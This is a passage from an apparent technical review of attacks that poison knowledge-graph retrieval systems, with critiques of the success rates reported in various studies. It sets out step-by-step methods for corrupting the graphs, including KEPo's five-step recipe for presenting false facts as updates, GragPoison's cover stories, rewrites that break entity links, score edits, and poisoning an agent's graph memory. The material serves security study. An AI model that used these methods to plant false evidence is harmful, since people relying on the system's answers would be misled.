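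influence of a triple = score of the target fact after training on all triples − its score after training without that triple

Retraining the model for every candidate would take too long, so researchers estimate each one's influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues approximated it in 2019 using the model's gradients, and Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several such estimates in 2021. Other methods need no access to the model and use logical rules found in the graph or comparisons between the meanings of triples.

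Li, Yao and colleagues (*LLMAtKGE*, 2025) gave a language model a shortlist of triples, asked it which to delete, and compared its choices with those of earlier methods. They attacked only facts that their models had originally ranked first. On WN18RR, a graph of relationships between words, the embedding model DistMult still ranked 84% of these facts first after random deletions. The share was 20% after deletions chosen using an influence estimate and 14% after deletions chosen by the language model.

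The choice of which facts to delete mattered much less on FB15k-237, where entities have many more connections. DistMult still ranked 54% of the facts first after random deletions and 48% after either kind of chosen deletion. Li and colleagues attribute this to the additional supporting facts around each entity. A fact in WN18RR often has one obvious piece of support, the same link in the opposite direction. For example, removing the triple that links "pyrexia" to "feverish" weakens the prediction of the one that links "feverish" to "pyrexia".

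In these experiments, deletion was also a stronger attack than addition. On WN18RR, DistMult still ranked 74% of the facts first after the best method of adding one triple per target. These results don't apply directly to KG-RAG, because the attack on embeddings changes what a model learns, while editing a KG-RAG system's graph after training changes only the evidence available to its models. To compute an influence score for KG-RAG, an attacker would have to rerun the system without each candidate triple, which isn't possible with access to only the graph.

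### Deletions under exact queries

LoSA, the deletion attack by Pokharel and colleagues, targets a system called MST5. MST5 answers with the result of a database query, so a model's parametric knowledge can't make up for a deleted fact. The attack deletes up to a set number of the triples that match the answer and the query, without ranking them by importance. The test used 208 questions and two knowledge graphs, DBpedia and Wikidata.

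Pokharel and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer changes to a different, non-empty one. The success rate was highest with a limit of seven deletions, at 33.3% on DBpedia and 11.4% on Wikidata. If empty answers also count, these rates rise to about 70% and 60%. Empty answers were at least as common as changed ones on DBpedia and about four times as common on Wikidata. With limits above seven, the success rate fell because more answers became empty.

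Some of the attacks counted as successes may have produced incomplete answers rather than false ones. When a query lists everything that matches a pattern, a deletion can only shorten the list. If someone asks for the films of a certain director and the attacker deletes one, every film the query returns is still correct. The definition of success appears to include this case. When a query ranks things, however, a deletion can make the answer false. If the attacker removes the longest river, a query for the longest river returns the second longest. Pokharel and colleagues found that questions with words such as "longest" or "oldest" were especially vulnerable, but they didn't publish a breakdown that would separate false answers from incomplete ones.

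The study attributes the attack's lower success rate on Wikidata partly to that graph's greater redundancy. This is plausible, but the two graphs also differ in their structure and in the queries they require, and the study did not test these differences separately. The deletions had little effect on questions that the attack did not target. With a limit of seven deletions, the F1 score on those questions was still 0.978.

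The system also had no way to detect that the fact was missing. *Generate-on-Graph* points out that translators trained on complete graphs keep producing the query for the direct fact, even when only an indirect route remains. They write the query without checking the graph, so nothing prompts them to try another one.

### Replacing a fact

LoSA adds nothing to the graph, so it is not a replacement attack, even though it aims for false but plausible answers. A replacement attack deletes a true triple and injects a false one in its place. In the toy graph, changing Halmer's country from Vestria to Corvia gives the generator one complete path and no contradiction, so the model's existing knowledge is the only protection left on that path.

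In principle, replacement should be more effective than deletion or injection alone, at least when the deleted triple is critical. If the graph still has the route through Lorn, the contradiction returns and the attacker needs a second deletion. But neither Zhao and colleagues nor Pokharel and colleagues tested the combination, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Because a replacement uses two edits, a fair test would compare it with two injections and with two deletions.

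## Corrupting a graph through the text it is built from

The edits described so far mostly required write access to the graph. When a language model builds the graph from documents, an attacker may get the same effect by changing the documents. This requires fewer privileges but gives the attacker less control, because the language model determines which statements become triples and which entities those triples connect.

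### From a false passage to a false link

A false statement in a document has to get through three steps before it works like an injected triple:

1. Extraction: the model that reads the document must turn the statement into a complete triple, with a head, a relation and a tail.
2. Merging: the software must match the triple's entities to ones already in the graph, so that the triple joins the facts a question depends on.
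3. Retrieval: the system must select the triple, or a summary that mentions it, as evidence for the question.

Suppose a language model extracted the toy graph from a collection of documents, and an attacker wants the system to say that the crew shot *The Grey Ferry* in Corvia. PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack on text retrieval, writes a passage that repeats the question, so that it ranks highly in a text search, and then asserts the wrong answer. The question states no fact, so the model may extract nothing from it. From the rest, it might extract something like (correct answer, is, Republic of Corvia). If the software doesn't recognise "Republic of Corvia" as Corvia, the graph gains two entities that are linked only to each other, and a search that starts at the film and follows links will never find them. Even if the software merges the two names, the new fact is attached to Corvia, which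 is three hops from the film.

Chen and colleagues give this as a main reason why ordinary poisoning works poorly against graph-based systems. Microsoft's GraphRAG makes poisoning harder still because it favours large communities of linked entities, so a fragment of two entities ranks low. Instructions hidden in a document for the language model to obey also tend to disappear, because they contain no entities or relations to extract.

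A passage stating that Halmer is in Corvia would work better, provided it used the name "Halmer" as the other documents do. The model would then probably extract (Halmer, located_in, Corvia), the same triple that a direct injection would add. An attacker who can't see the graph has to guess which names will match those in it.

If a false passage adds an isolated fragment to the graph, that isolation protects the system only if retrieval relies on links. LightRAG searches the original passages as well as the graph, so it can pass the false passage to the generator as plain text, regardless of what the extraction step produced from it.

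The source text can also be a conversation, as in *ShadowMerge* (May 2026), where the attacker plants false relations in an AI agent's graph memory. Suppose someone tells such an agent that Halmer is in Corvia. The claim does harm only if the agent attaches it to the Halmer already in its memory and looks up that entity when someone asks another question about the film. If several people share the memory, one of them could mislead the rest this way.

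### One false relation for many questions

GragPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, exploits the fact that different questions often depend on the same relation. In the toy graph, one competing triple that places Halmer in Corvia could change the answer to every question that depends on the town's location.

GragPoison first looks for relations that many of the target questions share. It then writes text that asserts a false, competing relation, adds other relations that support it, and puts these claims in a story that explains the conflict with the true fact. According to He, the original experiments found that the most influential part of the story was the claim that the false relation is more recent.

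He quotes the original paper's success rate of 89.2% for GragPoison without defences. Chen and colleagues reran the attack on three other sets of questions and got much lower rates, which depended heavily on the type of search. GragPoison succeeded on 54% of questions on average with GraphRAG's local search, which starts from the entities in a question, and on 11% with its global search, which uses the community summaries.

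A success rate per question also doesn't measure the attack's main advantage, which is how little text it needs. If one false relation causes wrong answers to ten questions, the attacker can write much less than someone who writes separate passages for each.

### A false fact presented as an update

In Knowledge Evolution Poison (KEPo), an attack designed by Chen and colleagues, the planted text keeps the true fact and presents the false one as a later development. In the toy case, the text would state that Halmer was in Vestria, then describe later events through which the town passed to Corvia.

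The attacker can't see the graph or the models, but can put questions to the system and read its answers. The attack has five steps:

1. Ask the target question and note the system's normal answer, which usually contains the true fact.
2. Find or infer a date for that fact.
3. Write a false event that supports the target answer, and give it a later date. Chen and colleagues used the date of the attack.
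4. Write a chain of events that leads from the true fact to the false one.
5. Invent an earlier state of affairs that leads up to the true fact, and add background that sounds authoritative.

Because the text repeats the true fact, the entities extracted from it are likely to match ones already in the graph. The false triples then join the part of the graph that retrieval reaches from the question.

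Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the chain of events. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text Y of n tokens (words or pieces of words) that follows a text X,

perplexity(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

Suppose a false statement of 10 tokens has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ given the true fact, so its perplexity is 100. If a 10-token chain of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ comes before the statement and makes it almost certain, the combined text has a perplexity of 10^(15/20), or about 5.6. Chen and colleagues argue that such text fits into the graph more easily.

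Most of that fall in perplexity comes from the length of the text. Even if the chain were as improbable as the bare statement, at 10⁻²⁰, the perplexity would drop from 100 to 10, because perplexity is calculated per token and the chain has twice as many tokens. GraphRAG also does not choose triples by perplexity. The argument makes it plausible that the text reads more naturally, but not that its content will be added to the graph.

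On a set of questions about stories, removing KEPo's two invented chains of events cut its success rate from 63.3% to 36.6% against LightRAG's local search, and from 50.7% to 29.3% against its global search. Longer planted text raised the success rate up to about 100 words, with little further gain beyond 120 words.

KEPo's lead over GragPoison depended on the questions. With GraphRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded on 63.2% of medical questions, against 28.7% for GragPoison. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, KEPo succeeded on 83.2% and GragPoison on 80.2%, and with LightRAG's local search GragPoison was slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues also tried to form a larger false community by inventing relations between the most connected entities in the planted texts for different questions. That raised the average success rates by only one or two percentage points.

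The fake amendments to building regulations in He's study also framed false claims as updates, and every answer presented them as current. This approach may work especially well for building rules because they really do change by amendment. A false update to a film's shooting location would have to explain how a past event changed, and the toy example avoids this only by moving the town.

### Small changes to existing text

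*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who changes a few words in sources the system already relies on, such as Wikipedia pages, without adding any documents. One of the paper's two attacks changes the answers to chosen questions, and the other damages the graph as a whole. Both take effect when the software next builds the graph from the edited text.

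The targeted attack starts from an entity in the question and looks for the community where a small change should have the most influence. It scores each community that contains the entity:

score = (1 + degree) × (1 + betweenness) / log(1 + summary length)

Degree measures how many other entities in the community link directly to the target entity. Betweenness measures how often the target lies on the shortest paths between other entities. A community therefore scores high when the target is central to it and its summary is short. Within that community, the attack finds the source passages for the target and its direct neighbours, then ranks them by their importance in the graph, their similarity to the question and their emotional tone. GPT-4o then rewrites the top few passages to change facts or tone.

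Wen and colleagues tested this on *The Little Prince* and on Wikipedia's pages about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the Japanese asset price bubble. The attack succeeded on 93.1%, 89.5% and 91.2% of questions respectively, compared with an average of 70.4% for PoisonedRAG. The success rate was 55.8% with one passage rewritten, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three.

Two limitations weaken these figures somewhat. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question is worth three to five percentage points. Wen and colleagues also say that the attacker has no access to the graph, but computing the scores requires its communities, links and summaries. An attacker could build a copy by running the same software on the same text, but would need most of the collection. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they considered its access to the database white-box.

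The headline claim that the attack changed less than 0.06% of the text is based on the smallest edit, 48 words in *The Little Prince*. The average edit was 155 words in that book and more than 300 in each Wikipedia page. The book's stated length of 94,496 words is also doubtful, since the English version has roughly 17,000. The figure may be a count of characters, in which case the true percentages for the book are five or six times higher.

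The universal attack has a similar effect to deleting links from the graph, but it works by editing the source text. To connect facts from different sentences, a language model has to work out when a name, a pronoun and a phrase such as "the town" refer to the same thing. The attack weakens the clues the model uses to do this. Suppose a document says that the crew filmed in Halmer, and then that the town lies in Vestria. If an editor makes it unclear which town the second sentence is about, the model may create a new entity for that town and attach Vestria to it. The graph would then have no link between Halmer and Vestria, even though every sentence in the document still looks true.

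This attack needs no view of the graph. A language model finds the referring expressions in each passage and proposes small rewrites, and the attack estimates how much each rewrite would change the entities and relations extracted from that passage alone. (Wen and colleagues say that their scoring formula favours rewrites that stay close to the original meaning. As printed, it does the opposite, because it adds points for dissimilarity.)

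Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince* lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% with Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without considering what they referred to, lowered accuracy only to 85% in both systems. All of these scores are multiples of five, which would fit a test of 20 questions, but GraphRAG's fall from 19 correct answers to 10 on such a test would still be large.

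It is less certain that fragmentation caused the drop. Only 28% of the links in the GraphRAG version of the war page survived the attack, and 14% of those in the LightRAG version. If the attack had mainly split entities, the number of entities should have risen, but it fell slightly in every test, from 347 to 327 in the first. GraphRAG also lost more than four links for each changed word. Language models rarely extract the same graph twice, so some of those links might have disappeared even if the text had stayed the same. Wen and colleagues don't report a second extraction from the unedited text, which would have shown how many links disappear without an attack.

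LogicPoison, an attack published at the ACL conference in 2026, likewise targets the logical connections between facts instead of inserting false statements. In the toy case, it would break the step from Halmer to Vestria without claiming that the film was shot in Corvia. This kind of attack is poorly suited to producing one particular wrong answer, but it would be hard to detect by checking documents for false claims.

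### Does a graph make poisoning harder?

*GraphRAG under Fire* reports that GraphRAG resists simple poisoning better than text retrieval does, but that its graph also makes new attacks possible. The comparison by Chen and colleagues covers more systems. The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, over their three sets of questions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the attacker's target.

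| System and search | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval without a graph | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 61.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |

Every attack, including the two designed for graphs, did worse against every graph-based system than against plain text retrieval. The pattern holds for questions the system had answered correctly before the attack, so differences in ordinary accuracy don't explain it. Global search seems to protect most because a few planted passages have little influence on the summary of a large community.

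The protection is much weaker against KEPo, an attack that connects its false facts to true ones. KEPo's average success rate was only about 8 points lower with GraphRAG's local search than with text retrieval, and on MuSiQue the gap was 2 points. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by half in the same comparison.

He's thesis of November 2026 seems at first to contradict the idea that a graph needs its own kind of attack. He built a LightRAG system on official UK guidance about building regulations, with 850 passages from which a language model had extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The test had 150 questions, most of them about a specific value such as the minimum width of a staircase. He compared two attacks, each with five planted passages per question:

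- The text attack followed PoisonedRAG. Each passage repeated the question and asserted a false value in the style of a regulation.
- The graph attack adapted GragPoison. Each passage attached a rival relation to an entity that also occurred elsewhere in the regulations, and claimed a scope for it that conflicted with the real rule.

Before running the attacks, He predicted that the graph attack would do better than the text attack, but it succeeded on 22 questions and the text attack on 33. An attack counted as successful on a question only if it worked in at least two of three runs. For seven questions, He could not construct the graph attack, and these counted as failures.

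The result is good evidence against a large advantage for the graph attack, but weak evidence that the text attack is better. The outcomes differed on 29 questions: only the text attack succeeded on 20, and only the graph attack on 9. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least that lopsided in the text attack's favour would occur about 3% of the time. That did not meet the threshold He had set to allow for testing several hypotheses. Leaving out the seven questions narrows the gap to 31 against 22. The gap was also smaller for removing the correct value from the answer, which the graph attack did 50% to 52% of the time, about ten points behind the text attack.

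The two findings answer different questions. *GraphRAG under Fire* tests whether the same simple attack works less well when a system uses a graph. The main comparison in He's study is between two attacks on a system that already uses one. PoisonedRAG's success rate against LightRAG was 27% to 33% in the tests by Chen and colleagues and 22% in He's tests. These results are roughly consistent, although the studies addressed different questions and used different scoring rules.

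The real disagreement is about GragPoison, which beat PoisonedRAG on LightRAG in the tests by Chen and colleagues and lost to it in He's. Several differences could account for this:

- He left out the claim that the false relation was more recent, in order to isolate the effect of targeting the graph. That claim was the strongest part of the original attack's cover story.
- He's text attack stated the false value outright, while the graph attack argued that a different rule applied. He's strict scoring, which required the false value to appear, probably favoured the direct statement.
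- LightRAG ran in a mode that combines the graph with a search of the original passages. Almost every attacked answer cited at least one planted passage, in both attacks, so the graph attack's passages had no trouble reaching the generator.

GragPoison should work best when questions share an entity, which He also tested. On 60 questions whose attacked entity also featured in another target question, the text attack succeeded 11 times and the graph attack 9 times. On the other 83, the counts were 20 and 13. The gap is smaller for questions that share an entity, as expected, but the counts are too low to be conclusive.

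The "text attack" and "graph attack" in the experiment by He overlapped more than their names suggest. Both consisted of documents, and LightRAG extracted entities and relations from all of them. The text attack added more new relations to the graph than the graph attack did, 7,186 against 6,416. The attacks differed in how their false passages were written, and each passage could reach the generator as text, through the graph, or both. The text attack still worked when the graph was switched off.

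The thesis covers one version of LightRAG with one language model and one small collection. The collection was also heavily contaminated, because He attacked the questions in two groups of 75, so the text attack placed 375 false passages beside 850 real ones. The attack might succeed less often in a larger collection, and He cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which success declined as the number of documents grew. With only one false passage per question, the system still cited that passage every time, and the attack succeeded on 16% of questions in one group and 11% in the other.

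He's experiment also shows how a graph can expose a system to attack in a way that plain retrieval would not. In one set of runs, He stopped the planted passages from reaching the generator as text. The attacker's value still replaced the correct one in 5 of 216 answers, while this happened in none of 450 runs on the clean collection. For two questions from a later batch, He inspected everything the generator received and found the false claim every time in the extracted descriptions of entities and relations.

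## Why retrievers pass edited facts on

Whether an attacker adds a false triple to the graph directly or plants it in a document, it can change an answer only if the retriever selects it. Retrievers select triples by their relevance to the question, and a false triple can be as relevant as a true one. For the question about where the crew shot *The Grey Ferry*, the true triple (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) and the injected triple (Halmer, located_in, Corvia) have the same head and relation, and both end at a country. A retriever would need other information to choose between them, such as the source of each triple, but none of the four main systems uses it.

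### How a false triple gets into the evidence

RoG collects every chain of triples that fits one of its planned relation paths, without ranking or discarding any, and Luo and colleagues passed all of these chains to the language model. A false triple therefore reaches the model whenever it completes a planned path, as (Halmer, located_in, Corvia) does.

GCR lets its model write only paths that exist in the graph. At each step, it multiplies the probability of the next piece of text by

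C = 1 if the text so far begins a stored path, otherwise 0

Before the injection, C is 0 for a path from Halmer to Corvia. Afterwards it is 1, as it is for Vestria. The constraint stops the model from inventing a path, but not from using a false path that is already in the graph. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the unconstrained model wrote a path giving Tampa as the birthplace of the American football player JaMarcus Russell, while the constrained model correctly wrote Mobile. If someone added the Tampa triple to the graph, the constraint would allow the same error.

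GCR's perfect score for faithful reasoning would not reveal the problem either. It would stay at 100%, because an injected path does exist in the graph and the score excludes wrong answers.

In the earlier toy calculation, G-Retriever left Corvia out because the three extra links needed to reach it would have subtracted more from the score than Corvia's prize would have added. The injected triple puts Corvia one link away from Halmer. That link subtracts 0.5 and the prize adds 1, so the best score rises from 4 to 4.5 and Corvia enters the evidence. The similarity search can't distinguish the false link from the true one, because G-Retriever compares the question with the text of each link, and both links have the text "located_in".

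SubgraphRAG scores triples one at a time, partly by their distance from the topic entity, which it calculates from the edited graph. In the clean toy graph, Corvia first gets a nonzero number in the third round, one round after Vestria. With the false triple, both Halmer and Port Essel point to Corvia, so Corvia gets 0.5 in the second round, the average of Halmer's 1 and Port Essel's 0. Vestria still gets a higher number, 1, but only because fewer triples point to it. The scoring network learned to pick out triples on short routes from topic entities to answers, and the false triple creates another short route.

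Li and colleagues also chose to embed heads, relations and tails separately, partly because this works better for new combinations of known entities and relations. The triples that Zhao and colleagues inject are such combinations.

The same is true in a broader sense of the other systems, whose designers wanted them to use new facts without retraining. Luo and colleagues recommend relation paths because relations change less than entities, so a system can keep following the same path to the latest facts. They also ran GCR on two graphs that were not used in its training. A new false fact reaches these systems in the same form as a new true one, so a retriever that automatically accepts updates will accept both.

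### Injected triples in over 90% of questions

Zhao and colleagues checked how often the evidence retrieved by RoG and SubgraphRAG included their false triples. They report that it did for over 90% of attacked questions, and that the rate was high for both systems on both test sets. They conclude that retrievers have no effective way to exclude false triples.

Retrievers seem to pass on false answers about as easily as true ones. On clean graphs, according to Li and colleagues, SubgraphRAG's evidence contains on average 94% of a question's correct answers on WebQSP and 91% on CWQ, while RoG's contains 81% and 84%. The comparison slightly favors the false answers, because a question counts as contaminated even if the retriever passes on only a few of its 20 injected triples.

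A good deal of the 90% probably comes from putting the edits next to the topic entity. Zhao and colleagues placed every false triple in the small extract that accompanies its question, which is also where the retriever searches. GCR's tree stops two hops from the topic entity, and SubgraphRAG gives triples far from it a probability of zero. Neither would have considered the same false triple elsewhere in Freebase.

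Within the extract, some false triples would get through by chance. SubgraphRAG returns 100 triples out of about 4,250, so a retriever that picked 100 at random would return any given triple with a probability of about 2.4%. The chance that it would return at least one of 20 injected triples is

1 − (1 − 100/4,250)²⁰ ≈ 38%

The actual ratio is far higher, so relevance does most of the work, but the baseline is well above zero.

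RoG was almost certain to retrieve the false triples, because the attack used RoG's own planner to place them and RoG keeps everything it finds on its planned paths. The SubgraphRAG result is more informative because SubgraphRAG doesn't use that planner.

Zhao and colleagues don't report what share of the random edits the retrievers returned. Those edits also touched the topic entity, so a share similar to that of the adversarial edits would show that location matters most, and a much lower one would show that the false triples have to fit the question. Random edits barely lowered accuracy on WebQSP, but this doesn't show that the retrievers left them out, because the generator may have received them and not used them.

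The 90% figure is still realistic for an attacker who can read the graph and knows the question, since that attacker can always choose the best location for the edit. It is much weaker evidence about someone who adds false facts without knowing what people will ask.

### Letting false evidence in and pushing true evidence out

An edit can harm retrieval by putting false facts into the evidence or by keeping true ones out. Deletion keeps a true fact out directly, but injection can do so only if the retriever has limited space and a false triple displaces a true one. The table shows the limits in the four systems and their WebQSP scores, in percent, from Zhao and colleagues.

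| System | Limit on the evidence | Precision, clean | Precision, attack | Recall, clean | Recall, random edits | Recall, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Three relation paths, any number of chains | 74.0 | 34.2 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 63.9 |
| GCR | Ten paths | 77.6 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| SubgraphRAG | 100 triples | 74.0 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 |
| G-Retriever | Cost for each link | 66.4 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 48.0 |

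Precision falls when a system adds wrong answers, and recall falls when it leaves out correct ones. In all four systems, precision fell further than recall, which suggests that adding false evidence did more damage than losing true evidence.

RoG lost the most recall even though its search doesn't limit the number of chains. If it generates the same plans before and after the attack, it should still retrieve all the true chains, so the generator must have left out correct answers it was given, unless the list of chains was too long for the model's input. The published case about Michelle Bachelet doesn't quite fit this explanation. RoG reached Spanish through one relation before the attack and a different one afterwards, which shouldn't happen with identical plans, but the case may show only some of the retrieved chains.

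It is more plausible that false triples crowd out true ones in GCR, where up to 20 false triples compete with the true ones for a place in the ten paths the fine-tuned model selects. But GCR's recall fell by only 5 points, so either the fine-tuned model must usually have kept a true path among the ten, or the final model could answer without one.

In SubgraphRAG, 20 injected triples could take up a fifth of the 100-triple list. They would displace the triples at the bottom, which don't seem to contribute much. When Li and colleagues doubled the list to 200 triples, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score on WebQSP rose only from 77.5 to 77.8.

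G-Retriever shows the clearest sign of crowding out. Random edits lowered its recall by 3.6 points, more than half the drop caused by the attack, but raised its precision from 66.4% to 68.6%. These changes are consistent with irrelevant triples displacing useful ones without suggesting plausible wrong answers. However, its F1 score barely changed under random edits, and without repeated runs the pattern could be noise.

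GCR's constraint can worsen the effect of a deletion. If someone removes (Halmer, located_in, Vestria), C becomes 0 for the true path, and the model can't generate that path even if it knows the fact from training. It can still give Vestria as its tentative answer, because GCR lifts the constraint once the path is complete, but the answer would have to follow a path that doesn't support it. Systems that use the graph to move between documents are similarly vulnerable, because deleting a bridge triple can keep them from reaching a passage that is still in the collection.

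### Present in the evidence but out of reach

Evidence can also contain the correct answer without the facts that connect it to the question. Suppose a retriever returns (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) but not (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Halmer). The evidence then includes Vestria, but Vestria isn't reachable from the film because no retrieved fact links the film to Halmer.

Kumar and Mishra drew attention to this difference in August 2026, in a study that rewords questions and leaves the graph alone. Their main target, GNN-RAG, works in four stages:

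1. An entity linker finds the topic entities.
2. The system builds a subgraph around them with personalised PageRank. This method scores each entity by how often a random walk would land on it if the walk kept restarting from the topic entities.
3. A graph neural network picks likely answers from the subgraph.
4. A language model writes the final answer.

For the main attack, a language model changed the structure of each question without changing its answer. It reversed the order of the steps, added a true but unnecessary condition, or used another name for an entity in the middle of the path. A reversed version of the toy question might be "Which country contains the town where the crew shot *The Grey Ferry*?"

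To find out which stage failed, Kumar and Mishra also gave the system the reworded question with the subgraph from the clean run. The table shows exact match on CWQ, in percent.

| Question | Subgraph from the clean run | Subgraph built for the reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.9 | no score given |
| Reworded | 52.76 | 0.68 |

Rewording the question lowered the score by 0.14 points when the subgraph stayed the same. Rebuilding the subgraph lowered it by another 52.08 points, so Kumar and Mishra attribute nearly all of the 52.22-point drop to subgraph construction. However, 2,612 of the 3,531 rebuilt subgraphs (74%) contained the correct answer, while the system answered 24 questions correctly.

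Kumar and Mishra call the other 2,588 answers "present-but-unreachable". This number is 2,612 minus 24, so it seems to include every wrongly answered question where the correct entity was present, whether or not a path was missing. One of their examples shows the problem clearly, although it uses a different rewording and a different way of building the subgraph. The question was which countries in the Chamorro Time Zone are in Oceania. After the rewording, the subgraph had 89 triples instead of 6,412. It still contained the correct answers, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, but they had too few links for the neural network to reach them.

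The distinction is sound, but the main results probably overstate the effect of rewording. The clean run appears to have started from the topic entities supplied with the test set, while the reworded run used the automatic linker. On CWQ, the linker finds a correct topic entity for only 57% of questions even in their original wording. The 52.08-point difference may therefore combine the effect of rewording with the effect of using less accurate topic entities. A result for the empty cell in the table would separate the two effects.

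Two other details support this. About 13% of the rewritten CWQ questions failed Kumar and Mishra's quality checks, and the system received the original wording instead. If it had answered those questions at its normal rate, they alone would have raised exact match for the whole set to about 7%, ten times the actual score of 0.68%. A further test that nominally used the same linker and the same form of PageRank scored 15.38%.

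Kumar and Mishra's explanation, that PageRank stays tied to the original order of the steps, is also hard to follow. This form of PageRank uses only the topic entities and the graph's links, not the wording of the question, and a question asked in reverse needs the same facts.

Kumar and Mishra ran a fairer comparison on MetaQA, a set of film questions, using the same linker and retrieval for the original and reworded questions. Rewording then changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. They take this as evidence that PageRank caused the collapse on CWQ, since the MetaQA system simply collects an entity's neighbourhood instead. They may be right, but the MetaQA result would also fit if the collapse had come mostly from the change of starting point.

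The numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to graph edits, but the distinction is still relevant. Deleting (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Halmer) leaves Vestria in the graph. SubgraphRAG doesn't require its triples to be connected, so it might still return the triple that places Halmer in Vestria. A test that only looked for the correct answer in the evidence would then detect no damage. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their deletion benchmark by checking whether the evidence contained a complete alternative path.

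Injection leaves the true path in the graph, so the correct answer becomes unreachable only if false triples crowd part of that path out of the retrieved evidence. Reaching the false answer can also require a complete path. When Zhao and colleagues connect a target through a random entity, the false path needs two injected triples, and one alone doesn't lead to the target. They describe the 90% in one place as the share of questions with at least one injected triple in the evidence, and in another as the share with injected triples that can lead to a target. The second is the better measure, and it could be lower than the first.

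### Edits to the index instead of the facts

Some systems store data computed in advance as well as triples. Microsoft's GraphRAG keeps summaries of communities, and HippoRAG2 keeps scores that help decide which entities to retrieve first. In October 2026, Park and colleagues published an attack on these structures, which the systems use without checking. The attacker needs a sample of typical questions and write access to the structures after the system has built its index.

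The attack first looks for the entities that matter to the most questions. Each topic entity spreads influence through the graph, and the influence halves with every hop, up to four hops:

influence of an entity = sum over questions and their topic entities of 0.5^(distance in hops)

Suppose the sample has one question about *The Grey Ferry* and one about Halmer. Halmer gets 0.5 from the first and 1 from the second, a total of 1.5. Vestria, one hop further on, gets 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The attacker then edits the structures attached to the highest-scoring entities in one of three ways:

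- A summary edit adds false associations to the text that describes an entity.
- A link edit connects an entity to others that have little to do with it.
- A score edit lowers the stored scores of the most important entities and raises those of middling ones.

Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a correct answer became wrong. Their highest success rates on two sets of multi-hop questions were 92% and 88% for GraphRAG, and 88% and 94% for HippoRAG2.

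Only some of the edits fit the paper's description of the attack as one that changes how a system moves through the graph, not what the graph contains. Link edits worked best in three of the four cases, and adding misleading links is close to ordinary injection. Summary edits leave the triples unchanged but put false text where the generator can read it. With GraphRAG on one dataset, summary edits succeeded on 49% of questions, compared with 92% for link edits, but with HippoRAG2 on the other dataset both kinds of edit reached 89%.

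Score edits are the exception, and they produced the 94% with only 49 changes. In the toy graph, an attacker could lower Halmer's score until the system retrieved the director's birthplace instead. Every triple would still be true and none would be missing, so comparing the graph with a trusted copy would find nothing wrong. The attack retrieved ratio would also be zero, because the attack would inject no triples and do all its damage by keeping true evidence from being retrieved.

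Park and colleagues also emphasise that one change can affect many questions, since many searches use the same summary or score. They report between 3.4 and 6 affected questions per change. The principle is plausible, but three of the four ratios can't be right as defined. On one dataset, for example, 330 changes to HippoRAG2 at 5.8 questions each would mean about 1,900 affected questions, but the test had only 1,000. The researchers may have counted a question again for each change that touched it. The remaining ratio, 6 questions for each of 49 score edits, is at least possible and would mean those edits altered the answers to about 294 questions.

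## When the language model believes the edited evidence

A false triple in the evidence affects the answer only if the generator uses it. The generator also has parametric knowledge from training, which can contradict the evidence. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. For example, if a well-known film was shot in France but an edited graph places the shoot in Spain, the model learned "France" in training and receives "Spain" in its prompt.

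Developers usually want the model to follow the evidence, because the graph supplies newer or private facts. If a company moves its office, the system should give the new address even though the model learned the old one. But a false address would look the same to the model, because it would also contradict the model's training. The model knows nothing about the film *The Grey Ferry*, so Corvia doesn't contradict anything it learned, and it has no reason to doubt that answer if Corvia is the only country in the evidence. A model that rejected every surprising fact would resist injection, but it would also reject the correct updates that the graph is meant to supply.

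Two error rates describe the problem. They come from ClashEval, an earlier test with altered documents, and Dell’Oro, in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, applies them to KG-RAG:

- Context bias = among questions the model answers correctly without evidence, the share for which it follows false evidence
- Prior bias = among questions the model answers incorrectly without evidence, the share it still gets wrong with correct evidence

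Dell'Oro reports that in ClashEval, GPT-3.5 had a context bias of 62.6% and a prior bias of 5.7%. GPT-4o did better on both, at 31.3% and 4.1%. So a model can become harder to mislead, at least about facts it already knows, without becoming more likely to keep its own wrong answer when the evidence is correct.

### From retrieved targets to answers

The generator often leaves out false answers that the retriever passes on. Zhao and colleagues found that, on CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a target answer for only about half of the questions whose evidence contained one. When it did give one, targets tended to make up most of the answer. They call this response polarised because the false content is either absent from the answer or dominates it.

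The published averages fit that description for SubgraphRAG. On CWQ, targets made up an average of 30% of each answer, counting answers that contained no target. The other scores imply that between a third and a half of all answers contained a target, so targets must have made up between 60% and 90% of the list in those answers, on average.

RoG doesn't fit as well, because it often added targets to correct answers. Assuming no target happened to be correct, its WebQSP scores imply that at least 45% of its answers contained both a target and a correct answer.

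Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use their internal knowledge to filter out false content. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the models could answer the questions without the graph. The generator may also have rejected some targets because they met only one of a CWQ question's conditions.

### Six generators with the same evidence

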